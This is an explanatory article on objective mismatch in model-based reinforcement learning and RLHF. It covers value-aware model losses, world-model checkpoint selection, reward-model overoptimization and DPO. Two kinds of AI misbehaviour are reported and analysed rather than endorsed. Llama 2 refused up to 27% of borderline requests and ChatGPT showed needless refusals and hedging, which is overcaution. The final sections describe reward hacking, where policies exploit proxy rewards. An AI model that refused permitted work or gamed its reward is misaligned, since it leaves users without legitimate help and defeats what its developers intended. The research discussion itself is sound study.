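# Objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning and RLHF

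## Before 2020: learning a model first and optimizing against it second

Objective mismatch is a fault in systems that learn in stages. Designers optimize one objective and hope a second will improve too, although the two may not be correlated. For example, a robotics team may train a model to predict how a robot moves, then judge the outcome by how well the robot walks. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the fault in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, has the same fault. Model-based reinforcement learning, RLHF and the worry about them all predate the name.

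### Model-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and it receives a numerical reward. For a cart that has to balance a pole, the state consists of positions and speeds, the action is a push to one side, and the reward is high while the pole stands. A policy is the rule that chooses the actions. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value function gives the expected return from a given state.

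An agent could choose well by comparing actions if it knew the value of every state and how likely each action was to lead to each state. Model-based reinforcement learning (MBRL) estimates these probabilities with a dynamics model, a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and action. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes MBRL as a repeating loop in which the agent acts and records what happened, the learner updates the dynamics model on the records, and the learner then uses the model to help update the policy. The model update is usually a maximum-likelihood fit, which means choosing the parameters that give the recorded next states the highest log-likelihood (the log of the probability that the model assigns to them). The policy update can use a planner to search the model for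 the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, or it can train a policy on simulated experience.

Learning a model first is attractive because simulated steps take little effort, while real ones may be slow or dangerous. But the maximum-likelihood fit does not use the reward, so it penalizes an error about something that decides the task no more than an equally improbable error about something irrelevant.

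### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so RLHF learns the reward too. Lambert and Calandra trace the method from continuous-control problems in 2017 to language models in 2019. In its most common form, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model to these choices, typically a language model with an added output that gives each answer a single score. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, a maximum-likelihood fit then means minimizing the average over all comparisons of

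log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

This loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. (Lambert and Calandra print the two scores in the opposite order. That is a slip, since minimizing their version would raise the score of the rejected answer.)

In the second stage the language model becomes the policy. The prompt serves as the state and the whole answer as one action, after which the episode ends, so the return is just the reward model's score. Training maximizes

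E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start),

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π generates, and π_start the language model as it was before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. The factor β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Engineers include this KL penalty because they can trust a reward model only on answers resembling those in its training comparisons.

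Engineers train and use the dynamics model and the reward model in similar ways. They fit each model to recorded data by maximum likelihood, check its accuracy on held-out data, and then use an optimizer to search for whatever scores highest under that model.

### Why accuracy seemed enough

The practice of fitting a model first and optimizing against it later comes from control engineering. In system identification, an engineer drives a machine through a designed series of inputs, fits a model of its dynamics to the measurements, and then uses that model for whatever task comes up. Lambert and colleagues note that this assumes trajectories that cover the entire space of states and actions, practically unlimited data, and a model that holds globally. Under those assumptions, the engineer can ignore the task while fitting, because the model will be accurate in any state the task reaches. MBRL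 deliberately gives up much of this. Its main appeal is that it learns from few trials, and most of its data come from policies already pursuing one goal, so large regions of the space stay unexplored.

Theory also seemed to support this practice. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved a "simulation lemma" for environments with a finite number of states. If all of a model's transition probabilities and expected rewards are nearly right, then any policy has nearly the same discounted return in the model as in the environment. The paper's algorithm could meet that condition because it counted a state as known only after trying every action there many times. The paper did not cover the state spaces that later MBRL dealt with, which are too large for this method.

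Wei and colleagues cite a newer version, which they take from Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. It needs the model to be accurate only on average over the data, and it allows the policy to change:

|return in the model − return in the environment| ≤ √2 · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · (√ε_model + 2√ε_policy).

Here R_max is the largest possible reward magnitude. ε_model bounds the average KL divergence between the true and predicted next-state probabilities, over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. ε_policy bounds the KL divergence between the new policy and the data-collecting one, in the state where that divergence is largest. A model's expected log-likelihood falls short of the best possible by exactly its KL divergence from the truth, so raising the likelihood lowers ε_model. Keeping the new policy close to the data-collecting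 one lowers ε_policy. The KL penalty in RLHF similarly keeps the language model close to its starting point.

With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a model error of 0.01 and no policy shift, the bound is 1.414 × 0.99 / 0.0001 × 0.1, or about 1,400, although no return can exceed 100. (Xu and colleagues print the lemma without the factor γ, which makes the bound 1,414.) The bound excludes nothing until the model error drops below about 0.00005.

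Part of this slack comes from the method of proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observed that the usual proofs let the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a known reward function, their own bound is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

where ε_T limits the summed difference between true and predicted next-state probabilities in any state. They also proved that no smaller bound holds in general. If the KL divergence is 0.01 in every state, ε_T can be at most about 0.14, and the new bound is about 87.5.

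That is only slightly below 100, and large errors do occur. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the true environment has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the model the agent sometimes slips from it into a state that gives no reward. If the model's KL divergence in the rewarding state is 0.01, the probability of slipping is about 1% per step. The predicted return is then about 50, while the true return is 100.

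All these results concern the evaluation of one fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that when a planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, the loss is at most twice the evaluation error, so a nearly perfect model guarantees nearly optimal control. But the bounds do not rank imperfect models. If two models are both noticeably inaccurate, the one with the better likelihood may well give the worse policy.

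### An example with a lamp

Suppose an agent must choose once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action succeeds with probability 0.4 and gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the safe action is better. After a risky action, a lamp also lights with probability 0.9, independently of success and with no effect on the reward. An engineer has two candidate models, both correct about the safe action. Model X has the correct probability for the lamp but overestimates the probability of success, while Model Y has the correct probability of success but puts the lamp's probability at 0.5.

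| | Truth | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability that the lamp lights | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected log-likelihood of a risky transition | −1.00 | −1.08 | −1.37 |
| Better action according to the model | safe | risky | safe |
| Expected reward from that action | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In natural logarithms, X scores 0.4 log 0.6 + 0.6 log 0.4 = −0.754 on success and −0.325 on the lamp. Y scores −0.673 and −0.693. Y loses more on the lamp than it gains on success, so maximum likelihood selects X, and a planner that relies on X takes the risky action and earns 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. More data would not help, because these scores are expected values and a larger sample only makes the selection of X more certain. A third candidate with both probabilities right would help, because it would have the highest likelihood and also lead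 the planner to the safe action. The problem arises when the model class is misspecified, meaning that it contains no model that matches the truth, and fitting has to accept more error in one place to reduce it in another.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the log-loss "an overkill" for this purpose because it ignores the structure of the decision problem. For a given state and action, their value-aware loss is the squared difference between the mean value of the next state under the true probabilities and its mean value under the model's probabilities. In the lamp example, the value is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, whatever the lamp does. Model X then has a loss of (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04 and model Y a loss of 0, so Y is correctly ranked as the better model.

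However, the learner does not know the value function in advance, so Farahmand and colleagues took the worst case over a class of value functions that the planner might use, and averaged the result over the data. In the example, this works only if the class contains no function that depends on the lamp. If it includes a function that is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, model Y has a loss of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 and again ranks below X.

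Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the worst case with the planner's current estimate of the value function and refitted the model each time the estimate changed. He did this because the worst-case problem is hard to solve in general. He also explained why maximizing likelihood is an indirect way to get accurate values. The value error is at most √(2 · KL) times the largest value, but it can be far smaller. For model Y, the KL divergence is 0.37, so the bound is 0.86, but the actual error is zero.

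Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018) proved in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that minimizing the value-aware loss is equivalent to minimizing an ordinary distance between distributions, the Wasserstein distance, if value functions change only gradually from state to state. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability a model misplaces and how far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that how much the irrelevant detail hurts in practice depends on the task. Advocates of value-aware learning expect the harm to grow with the size of the observations, as with camera images.

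### Who had seen the problem

Four years before the value-aware loss, Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* that when the model class is misspecified, even unlimited data and computation do not guarantee that the model with the smallest prediction error leads to the best policy. They instead selected the model by reward. Their algorithm changes one model parameter at a time, computes the resulting policy, and estimates that policy's return by stitching together recorded transitions close to the path it would take. It keeps the change if the estimated return rises. The method often beat maximum likelihood on two standard simulated problems and on a physical device that had to keep a plate pointed upstream in flowing water. However, the return estimates are less reliable when the data are sparse, and the guarantee of finding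 the best model in the class requires infinitely dense data.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses a limit of earlier methods, which could guarantee good control only by assuming that the real system belonged to the model class. It presents an iterative method that drops this assumption, provided that some model in the class has low training error and the learner has a good exploration distribution. By 2014 the subject had its own workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *From Bad Models to Good Policies*, whose organizers asked how misspecified models could still lead to good policies.

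Researchers knew before 2020 that a better predictor can make a worse controller. Lambert and colleagues named the problem that year, described it as two decoupled optimizations repeated over many cycles, and ran experiments on how closely likelihood and reward are related. They cite both of Farahmand's papers, among other related work, and remark that none of these papers "formalize or explore the underlying mismatch issue in detail". This is reasonable as a remark about measurement but less fair to the theory, since Farahmand had already written down a loss that separates the two objectives, and Joseph and colleagues, whom they do not cite, had identified the optimization of "a quantity other than the performance" as the source of the bias.

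## 2020 to 2026: prediction accuracy and control in model-based reinforcement learning

### The 2020 experiments

Lambert and colleagues wrote their two decoupled optimizations as follows:

Training: choose θ to maximize Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a) over the recorded transitions.

Control: choose the next actions to maximize E[Σ r(s, a)] over the steps that the model predicts.

Here p_θ is the dynamics model with parameters θ. The reward r appears only in the second objective.

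Their experiments used PETS, an algorithm that Chua and colleagues published in 2018. Its neural networks predict a probability distribution over the next state. At each step a planner tries out hundreds of action sequences in the model, refines the best ones, carries out the first action of the winner and plans again. The team collected 1,000 models for cartpole, the pole-balancing task, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They then compared each model's log-likelihood with the mean reward of its controller over ten trials. The correlation depended on the data used to measure likelihood:

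| Data | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy data, from a PETS run that solved the task | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points spread over the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Three of the six correlations are moderate, so likelihood carries some information about reward. The low values in the last row are unsurprising, because a controller gains little from accuracy in states it never visits. Ten noisy trials and a ceiling on the reward would lower the correlation for any measure, so Lambert and colleagues are too strict when they write that sound assumptions would give a perfect one. The relationship was tighter on both tasks when they computed likelihood from whole trajectories instead of shuffled transitions.

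They also trained cartpole models on data from the whole state space and tested the controller after every epoch (one pass through the data). With probabilistic networks, reward peaked and then fell, while validation loss was still slowly improving at epoch 500. Choosing the model with the best validation loss would therefore have produced a worse controller.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" (2020) describes an adversarial test on a cartpole model with which a controller earned a reward of 176. The test searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. A model that leads to poor control can therefore have nearly the same parameters and likelihood as one that leads to good control, although the test does not show how often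 ordinary training produces such models.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" proposes multiplying each transition's loss by a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest point on an expert trajectory. A transition at distance 3 counts about 5% as much as one on the trajectory. On cartpole this improved control when data were scarce, but results varied more with larger datasets. Training only on points very near the trajectory made control worse, because the real controller strays from it. The method is also impractical, since it requires the optimal trajectory before learning starts. Weighting by reward would remove that requirement, but it would make the model accurate mainly near the goal and less accurate along the route to it.

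This evidence comes from two simulated tasks and one algorithm, and the epoch and adversarial tests cover only cartpole. The results show that a model's likelihood can be a poor predictor of control performance, but they don't establish how poor it is in general.

### Remedies and their limits

In 2023, Wei and colleagues surveyed the proposed remedies. They screened 85 search results and kept 46 papers on decision-aware model learning, which means training a model to improve the decisions made with it. They sorted the methods into four families: distribution correction, control as inference, value equivalence and differentiable planning.

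Distribution correction keeps maximum likelihood but changes how much each transition counts. In Transition Occupancy Matching, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, the model M̂ maximizes

E[w(s, a, s′) · log M̂(s′ | s, a)].

The weight w is large for transitions that the current policy would often produce and small for those typical of older policies. The learner can estimate w during training, so the method needs no expert trajectory. On robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the method learned from fewer samples and reached higher returns than model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a standard method that uses unweighted likelihood. It also beat value-gradient weighting, described below, in all environments but one. However, the weights only change how much each transition contributes to the loss. The model must still predict every detail within a transition, so the irrelevant lamp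 in the earlier example would be a problem for this method too.

Control as inference derives the model's objective and the policy's from a single probability calculation. In Mismatched No More, by Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), both maximize the following sum, apart from a term that keeps the policy near a default:

E[Σ γ^t (log r(s_t, a_t) + log M(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log M̂(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t))].

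The expectation covers trajectories simulated in the model, and M is the true environment. A classifier trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones estimates the difference between the last two terms. The whole expression is a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return, so increasing it raises the minimum expected return. The objective favours predicted transitions towards high-reward states but penalizes departures from the real dynamics. On robot tasks such as opening a door, the method often beat MBPO by a wide margin. Its drawback is that the model is deliberately optimistic, so its predictions should not be read as neutral forecasts. Wei and colleagues add that researchers still design the underlying distributions largely by hand.

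Value equivalence, the largest family, descends from the value-aware loss of 2017 and requires only that a model give the right values. Voelcker and colleagues (2022) pointed out that such a loss can go wrong when the model predicts states for which the value function has no data. Their value-gradient weighting therefore uses the slope of the value function V at the next state that was actually recorded. For each coordinate j of the state, it penalizes

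(∂V/∂s_j)² · (predicted s′_j − recorded s′_j)².

An error in a coordinate that does not affect the value adds nothing to the loss. (Wei and colleagues print the slope without the square, but their derivation requires the square.) On two MuJoCo tasks, training with this loss beat maximum likelihood when the network had few layers or the state contained irrelevant coordinates. With a large enough network, the two methods converged to similar solutions.

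Differentiable planning adjusts the model according to the result of planning with it. In Optimal Model Design, by Nikishin and colleagues (2022), an inner problem finds the function Q(s, a), the return expected after action a in state s, that is consistent with the model. An outer problem then changes the model so that this Q minimizes

E[(r(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

on real transitions. Wei and colleagues consider this family the most direct solution, but note that it has seen limited use in reinforcement learning. The method beat maximum likelihood on cartpole and one MuJoCo task, again with a constrained network or distracting coordinates.

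Some gains did not carry over to harder tasks. Abachi (2020) trained a model to predict the direction in which the policy should change. This method did much better than maximum likelihood on a simple linear problem with irrelevant coordinates, but only matched it on the harder MuJoCo tasks. The best practical results come from larger systems. MuZero, which learns to predict rewards and values, matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without being given the rules. TD-MPC, which also predicts its own internal representation, outperformed the likelihood-based Dreamer-v3 on a set of 104 control tasks. These systems differ from their rivals in other ways besides the model's loss, so we cannot tell from their results how much the loss contributed.

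A moderately large network may be enough to overcome objective mismatch in low-dimensional robots, if value-gradient weighting and maximum likelihood perform equally well once the model has enough capacity. But adding irrelevant coordinates to the state restored the advantage of value-gradient weighting, and camera images contain far more irrelevant detail than the state vectors in these tests. Mismatch could therefore remain a problem for larger models trained on images.

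Palenicek and colleagues (2023) found that as a model becomes more accurate, further gains in accuracy improve the policy's performance less and less. This makes likelihood a poor way to choose between two good models, but it also suggests that a better loss would help little once the model is good.

Likelihood can be defended on Bayesian grounds, because one-step transitions contain all the information needed to learn the model and find the best policy, provided that the agent tracks its uncertainty over all possible models and accounts for it when planning. Wei and colleagues reply that this is generally intractable. Ensembles of networks, as in PETS, approximate it with less computation, but in the 2020 cartpole test their reward and validation loss were still best at very different epochs.

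### World models in 2026

Many recent dynamics models, now usually called world models, take camera images as input. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes each image as a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. Objective mismatch can still occur because the training loss is a prediction error, even though the encoder can drop irrelevant detail.

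In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) tested whether lower error in such a model means better planning. They trained released checkpoints of LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 15 million parameters, for five more epochs with three random seeds. To measure error in physical units, they trained a decoder to read positions and angles from the latent states of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted latent states. They then had a planner attempt 50 test problems with each checkpoint, repeating the evaluation with the same three planning seeds.

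On PushT, a task of pushing a block in two dimensions, the first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four epochs, the error fell by another 11%, but success rose only to 94.7%. Across the 15 checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010, whereas a good proxy would have a correlation close to −1. The limited room for improvement does not fully explain this, because success also stalled on starting positions that were rare in the training data, where it began at 80%, reached 89% after one epoch and ended at 87.5%. Results on other tasks were also irregular. In TwoRoom, a navigation task, the error fell by 93% but success dropped by 0.7 points.

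Noise limits what the study can show. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation cannot resolve differences below about 4 to 7 points, and after the first epoch, average success varied by only about one point. With so narrow a range, one would expect a correlation near zero even if a modest relationship existed. Small differences in error therefore cannot be used to rank checkpoints on this task, but large differences may still be informative, as the first epoch's results suggest.

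*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It proves that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the plans the planner considers. If no gap exceeds g, the chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost. That predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most g above the best plan's true cost. The validation loss cannot bound this gap, because it averages over recorded data, while the planner also considers actions that lead to states outside that data. At the chosen plan, only underestimates of cost are dangerous, because they make a bad plan look good.

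You et al. go further and state that the correlation between average error and success tends to zero once plans leave the training data. Their argument does not establish this, because average error could still correlate with success without bounding it. Their experiments give the claim some support. On PushT, three models with similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, succeeded in 84%, 78% and 92% of trials. Across all runs, validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, compared with 0.62 for accuracy on states that the planner could reach. But each setting had only three seeds, and choosing models by their accuracy on reachable states did no better than choosing them by their success.

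The first two versions of *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) claimed that a score computed from recorded data could be used to select world-model checkpoints without running them. Smolyanskiy and Shock later withdrew the claim. They trained world models on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a game in which a craft has to touch down softly. In the run they first analysed, the planner's smoothed return peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while validation loss kept improving. Their score measures how much of what the reward predictor responds to would show up in the next 25 observations, and in that run it had a correlation of −0.71 with return.

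In further runs, the correlations ranged from −0.71 to 0.79. Smolyanskiy and Shock chose a warning rule based on the score before applying it to 13 later runs. It caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm. They then screened 108 summaries of 27 offline measurements, and none passed a test corrected for the number of candidates. The best summary's correlation with one of the two outcomes had an absolute value of 0.82, but on 12 new runs its correlations with the two outcomes were −0.17 and −0.09. One configuration collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another with the same random seed.

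This negative result supports objective mismatch more strongly than the original claim supported the score, because it rests on many runs instead of one, though it still mostly concerns one game. None of the eight runs collapsed on Reacher, a simulated arm task used for contrast. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running a small number of tests with the planner in control.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that objective mismatch has recurred in world models that generate video, because researchers treat realistic images as evidence that a model can guide a robot. Among roughly forty recent works closest to decision-making, they found that the most common measurements were similarity to recorded video and the final success of a policy. Only about a dozen works checked whether the model ranks policies correctly. Almost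 none compared the predicted and real value of a policy that had been optimized against the model, although such optimization would exploit the model's errors.

Yu and colleagues accept that visual quality may well go along with usefulness and that some video models have nothing to do with control, so they limit their claim to models offered for decision-making. They cite two benchmarks that measure both visual quality and usefulness. WorldArena found that models rank differently by appearance than by function, and RoboWM-Bench found that video quality does not reliably predict whether a robot can carry out the actions shown. RoboWM-Bench depends on software that converts video into actions, so a failure can come from that software rather than the world model. Final policy success also reflects the optimizer and the reward model, so Yu and colleagues want to see tests of how the world model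 responds to changed actions alongside it.

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) extended the term to simulated people in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*. They trained robot policies against eight models of human drivers and six models of people handing over an object. Standard measures of similarity to human behaviour did not consistently identify the models that produced the best policies. A model could also score well on such measures and still be unrealistic. The driver model closest to human data on four hand-picked features, such as speed and distance to the car ahead, had a crash rate of 63%. Jiang and colleagues also found that a policy can do better when trained against a different distribution of human behaviour than when trained against the one used in the test, so a perfect model of people is not always the best model to train against.

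## 2023: the argument that RLHF has the same problem

On 31 October 2023, Lambert and Calandra posted *The Alignment Ceiling*, a position paper with no experiments of its own, which they revised in February 2024. They argue that RLHF will not deliver its full benefits until researchers solve objective mismatch. They dispute three assumptions: that a language model is improving as long as its reward rises, that evaluations cover what people use the model for, and that a reward model trained to predict preferences is a suitable target for optimization.

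### The three links

In MBRL, the mismatch is between the dynamics model and the policy. RLHF adds a third part, the evaluations developers use to judge the finished model. Lambert and Calandra examine each pair of parts.

The obvious danger in training a policy against a reward model is that the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Lambert and Calandra add that the reward model that is easiest to train against may not be the one whose scores best track quality. Teams that train large models often use extra computation to search for stable runs with steadily rising reward, which Lambert and Calandra think makes a mismatch more likely.

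Engineers train the reward model to agree with labellers' recorded choices, but the evaluations may instead measure correct answers to maths problems or win rates against other chatbots. The labellers are also not the people who will use the model.

Reward may rise while benchmark results stall or fall. Lambert and Calandra think this link, between the policy and the evaluations, contributes least to the mismatch but shows it most clearly, because anyone can plot the two curves side by side. They call the other two links central, without ranking one above the other. The low ranking makes sense because this link is hardly separate from the others. Apart from differences between training and test prompts, the curves can diverge only if the reward model and the evaluations disagree about the policy's answers.

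Lambert and Calandra stress that RLHF, unlike MBRL, has no true reward supplied by the environment. The 2020 team could check its models against such a reward, but engineers can check an RLHF reward model only against more human judgements or benchmarks. Many remedies from MBRL therefore do not carry over to RLHF, and the 2023 claim is also harder to test than the 2020 one.

### The evidence at the time

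Lambert and Calandra report that reward models agreed with held-out human choices only 60–75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) lists similar figures, from about 57% to 70%, for models that judged summaries. Low accuracy alone does not make a reward model a bad target, because people disagree with one another and even a perfect reward model would fall well short of 100%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias drew artificial labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on a large reward model's scores, and 33.6% of the labels went against the higher score. The model used to generate the labels would therefore be only 66.4% accurate on them.

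The best experimental evidence came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, or best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

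As optimization went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This late stage is called overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these formulas:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gains and β the later damage. For best-of-N, the score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the best attainable score. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

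Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

One result fits the mismatch argument less well. Proxy reward models with the same validation loss seemed about equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence, but it suggests that validation loss was a fair guide for choosing between reward models, even though a rising proxy score was a poor sign that the policy was still improving.

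The simulation leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. In *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert was frustrated that public research on overoptimization relied on simulated reward models. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment at Anthropic that did use human labels. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

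Schulman, who had worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, took up the same theme in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. He described RLHF as a series of approximations and warned that each can move the outcome further from what the developers wanted. He distinguished several sources of error: the reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may overfit its training data, or the policy may train too hard against it. Lambert and Calandra cite the talk for ChatGPT's symptoms, which included wordiness, hedging, self-doubt and needless refusals. These are a developer's observations and do not show which part of the training caused them.

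The paper's most vivid example is Llama 2, Meta's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. In Meta's own tests, the model refused up to 27% of borderline requests, according to Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*. In that July 2023 post, Lambert suggested that such models had taken too many optimization steps against an imperfect reward model.

Lambert later revised this explanation. The textbook calls it inaccurate to blame the training method for the refusals, because they also reflected the developers' guidelines for the data and, in part, the instructions given to the deployed model. In *Lecture 9* of a 2026 course, Lambert attributes the refusals largely to an overly cautious period of development. If that is right, the reward model and the policy may have behaved roughly as the developers intended, and the mismatch was between what the developers and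 the users wanted, which a better optimizer would not have fixed.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that needs no separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the RLHF objective has a known solution: the best policy π* gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives

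r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Engineers can therefore put this expression into the usual pairwise loss (which Lambert and Calandra's Equation 1 gives with the sign reversed) and train the language model π directly by minimizing

log(1 + exp(β log(π(y_rejected | x) / π_start(y_rejected | x)) − β log(π(y_chosen | x) / π_start(y_chosen | x)))).

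Lambert and Calandra think DPO removes the link between reward model and policy, since one network serves as both. The other links remain, because developers still have to choose preference data and evaluations.

Later experiments suggest that even this overstated DPO's advantages. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, much as in the experiment of Gao and colleagues. With weak KL constraints, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

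Rafailov and colleagues also used the formula above to calculate the reward that each trained model implies. For DPO, the accuracy of this implied reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. A model can therefore do better on the training objective without giving better answers, even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. They argue that this happens because the loss is under-constrained. It depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the two recorded answers, so both answers can become less likely while probability moves to answers that appear in no comparison. However, the win rates rely on GPT-4's verdicts, which are only a proxy for human judgement.

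### The proposed remedies

Most of Lambert and Calandra's remedies concern the reward model. They want researchers to test it for consistency, resistance to adversarial attacks, and calibration. If a calibrated reward model gives each of a set of answers a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer about 70% of them. For training, they suggest better-calibrated probabilities and ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. They note in the revised version that ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not solve every problem. They also call for better public preference data, because no one had shown whether the existing datasets could produce models as good as the best ones.

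Lambert and Calandra also suggest value-guided sampling, which spends more computation while the model is answering, for example on a tree search that uses the reward model's values. They call for reproducible evaluations, because developers often report win rates on prompts they chose themselves and did not release. They also want new optimizers designed for language, with comparisons against simple baselines such as rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its highest-scoring answers.

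These proposals are sensible, but most of them improve one part at a time, and the paper argues that separate improvements don't necessarily produce a better model. Value-guided sampling even makes the system rely more on the reward model.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to the decision-aware learning of MBRL. In RLHF, the reward model learns from the starting model's answers but has to score those of a policy that has since changed, so even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy. The paper's method gives more weight to recorded answers that the current policy would be likely to produce, retrains the reward model with these weights and then continues training the policy. Transition Occupancy Matching does much the same for dynamics models. The corrected reward model led to a better policy without any new labels.

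### Mismatch, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Researchers usually discuss these failures under older names. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers them under "reward hacking, overoptimization, and Goodhart's law". Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, and Gao and colleagues regard overoptimization as a special case of it. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats reward hacking as a problem of decision-making under model misspecification. Joseph and colleagues had described the problem with dynamics models the same way in 2013.

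Objective mismatch is broader than any of these, but it describes a symptom without identifying the cause. Gao and colleagues show why the distinction matters. Suppose that a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. Such noise makes the gains smaller than they look, but it never turns them into losses. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall after the peak mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the policy may learn to write answers that are far too long.

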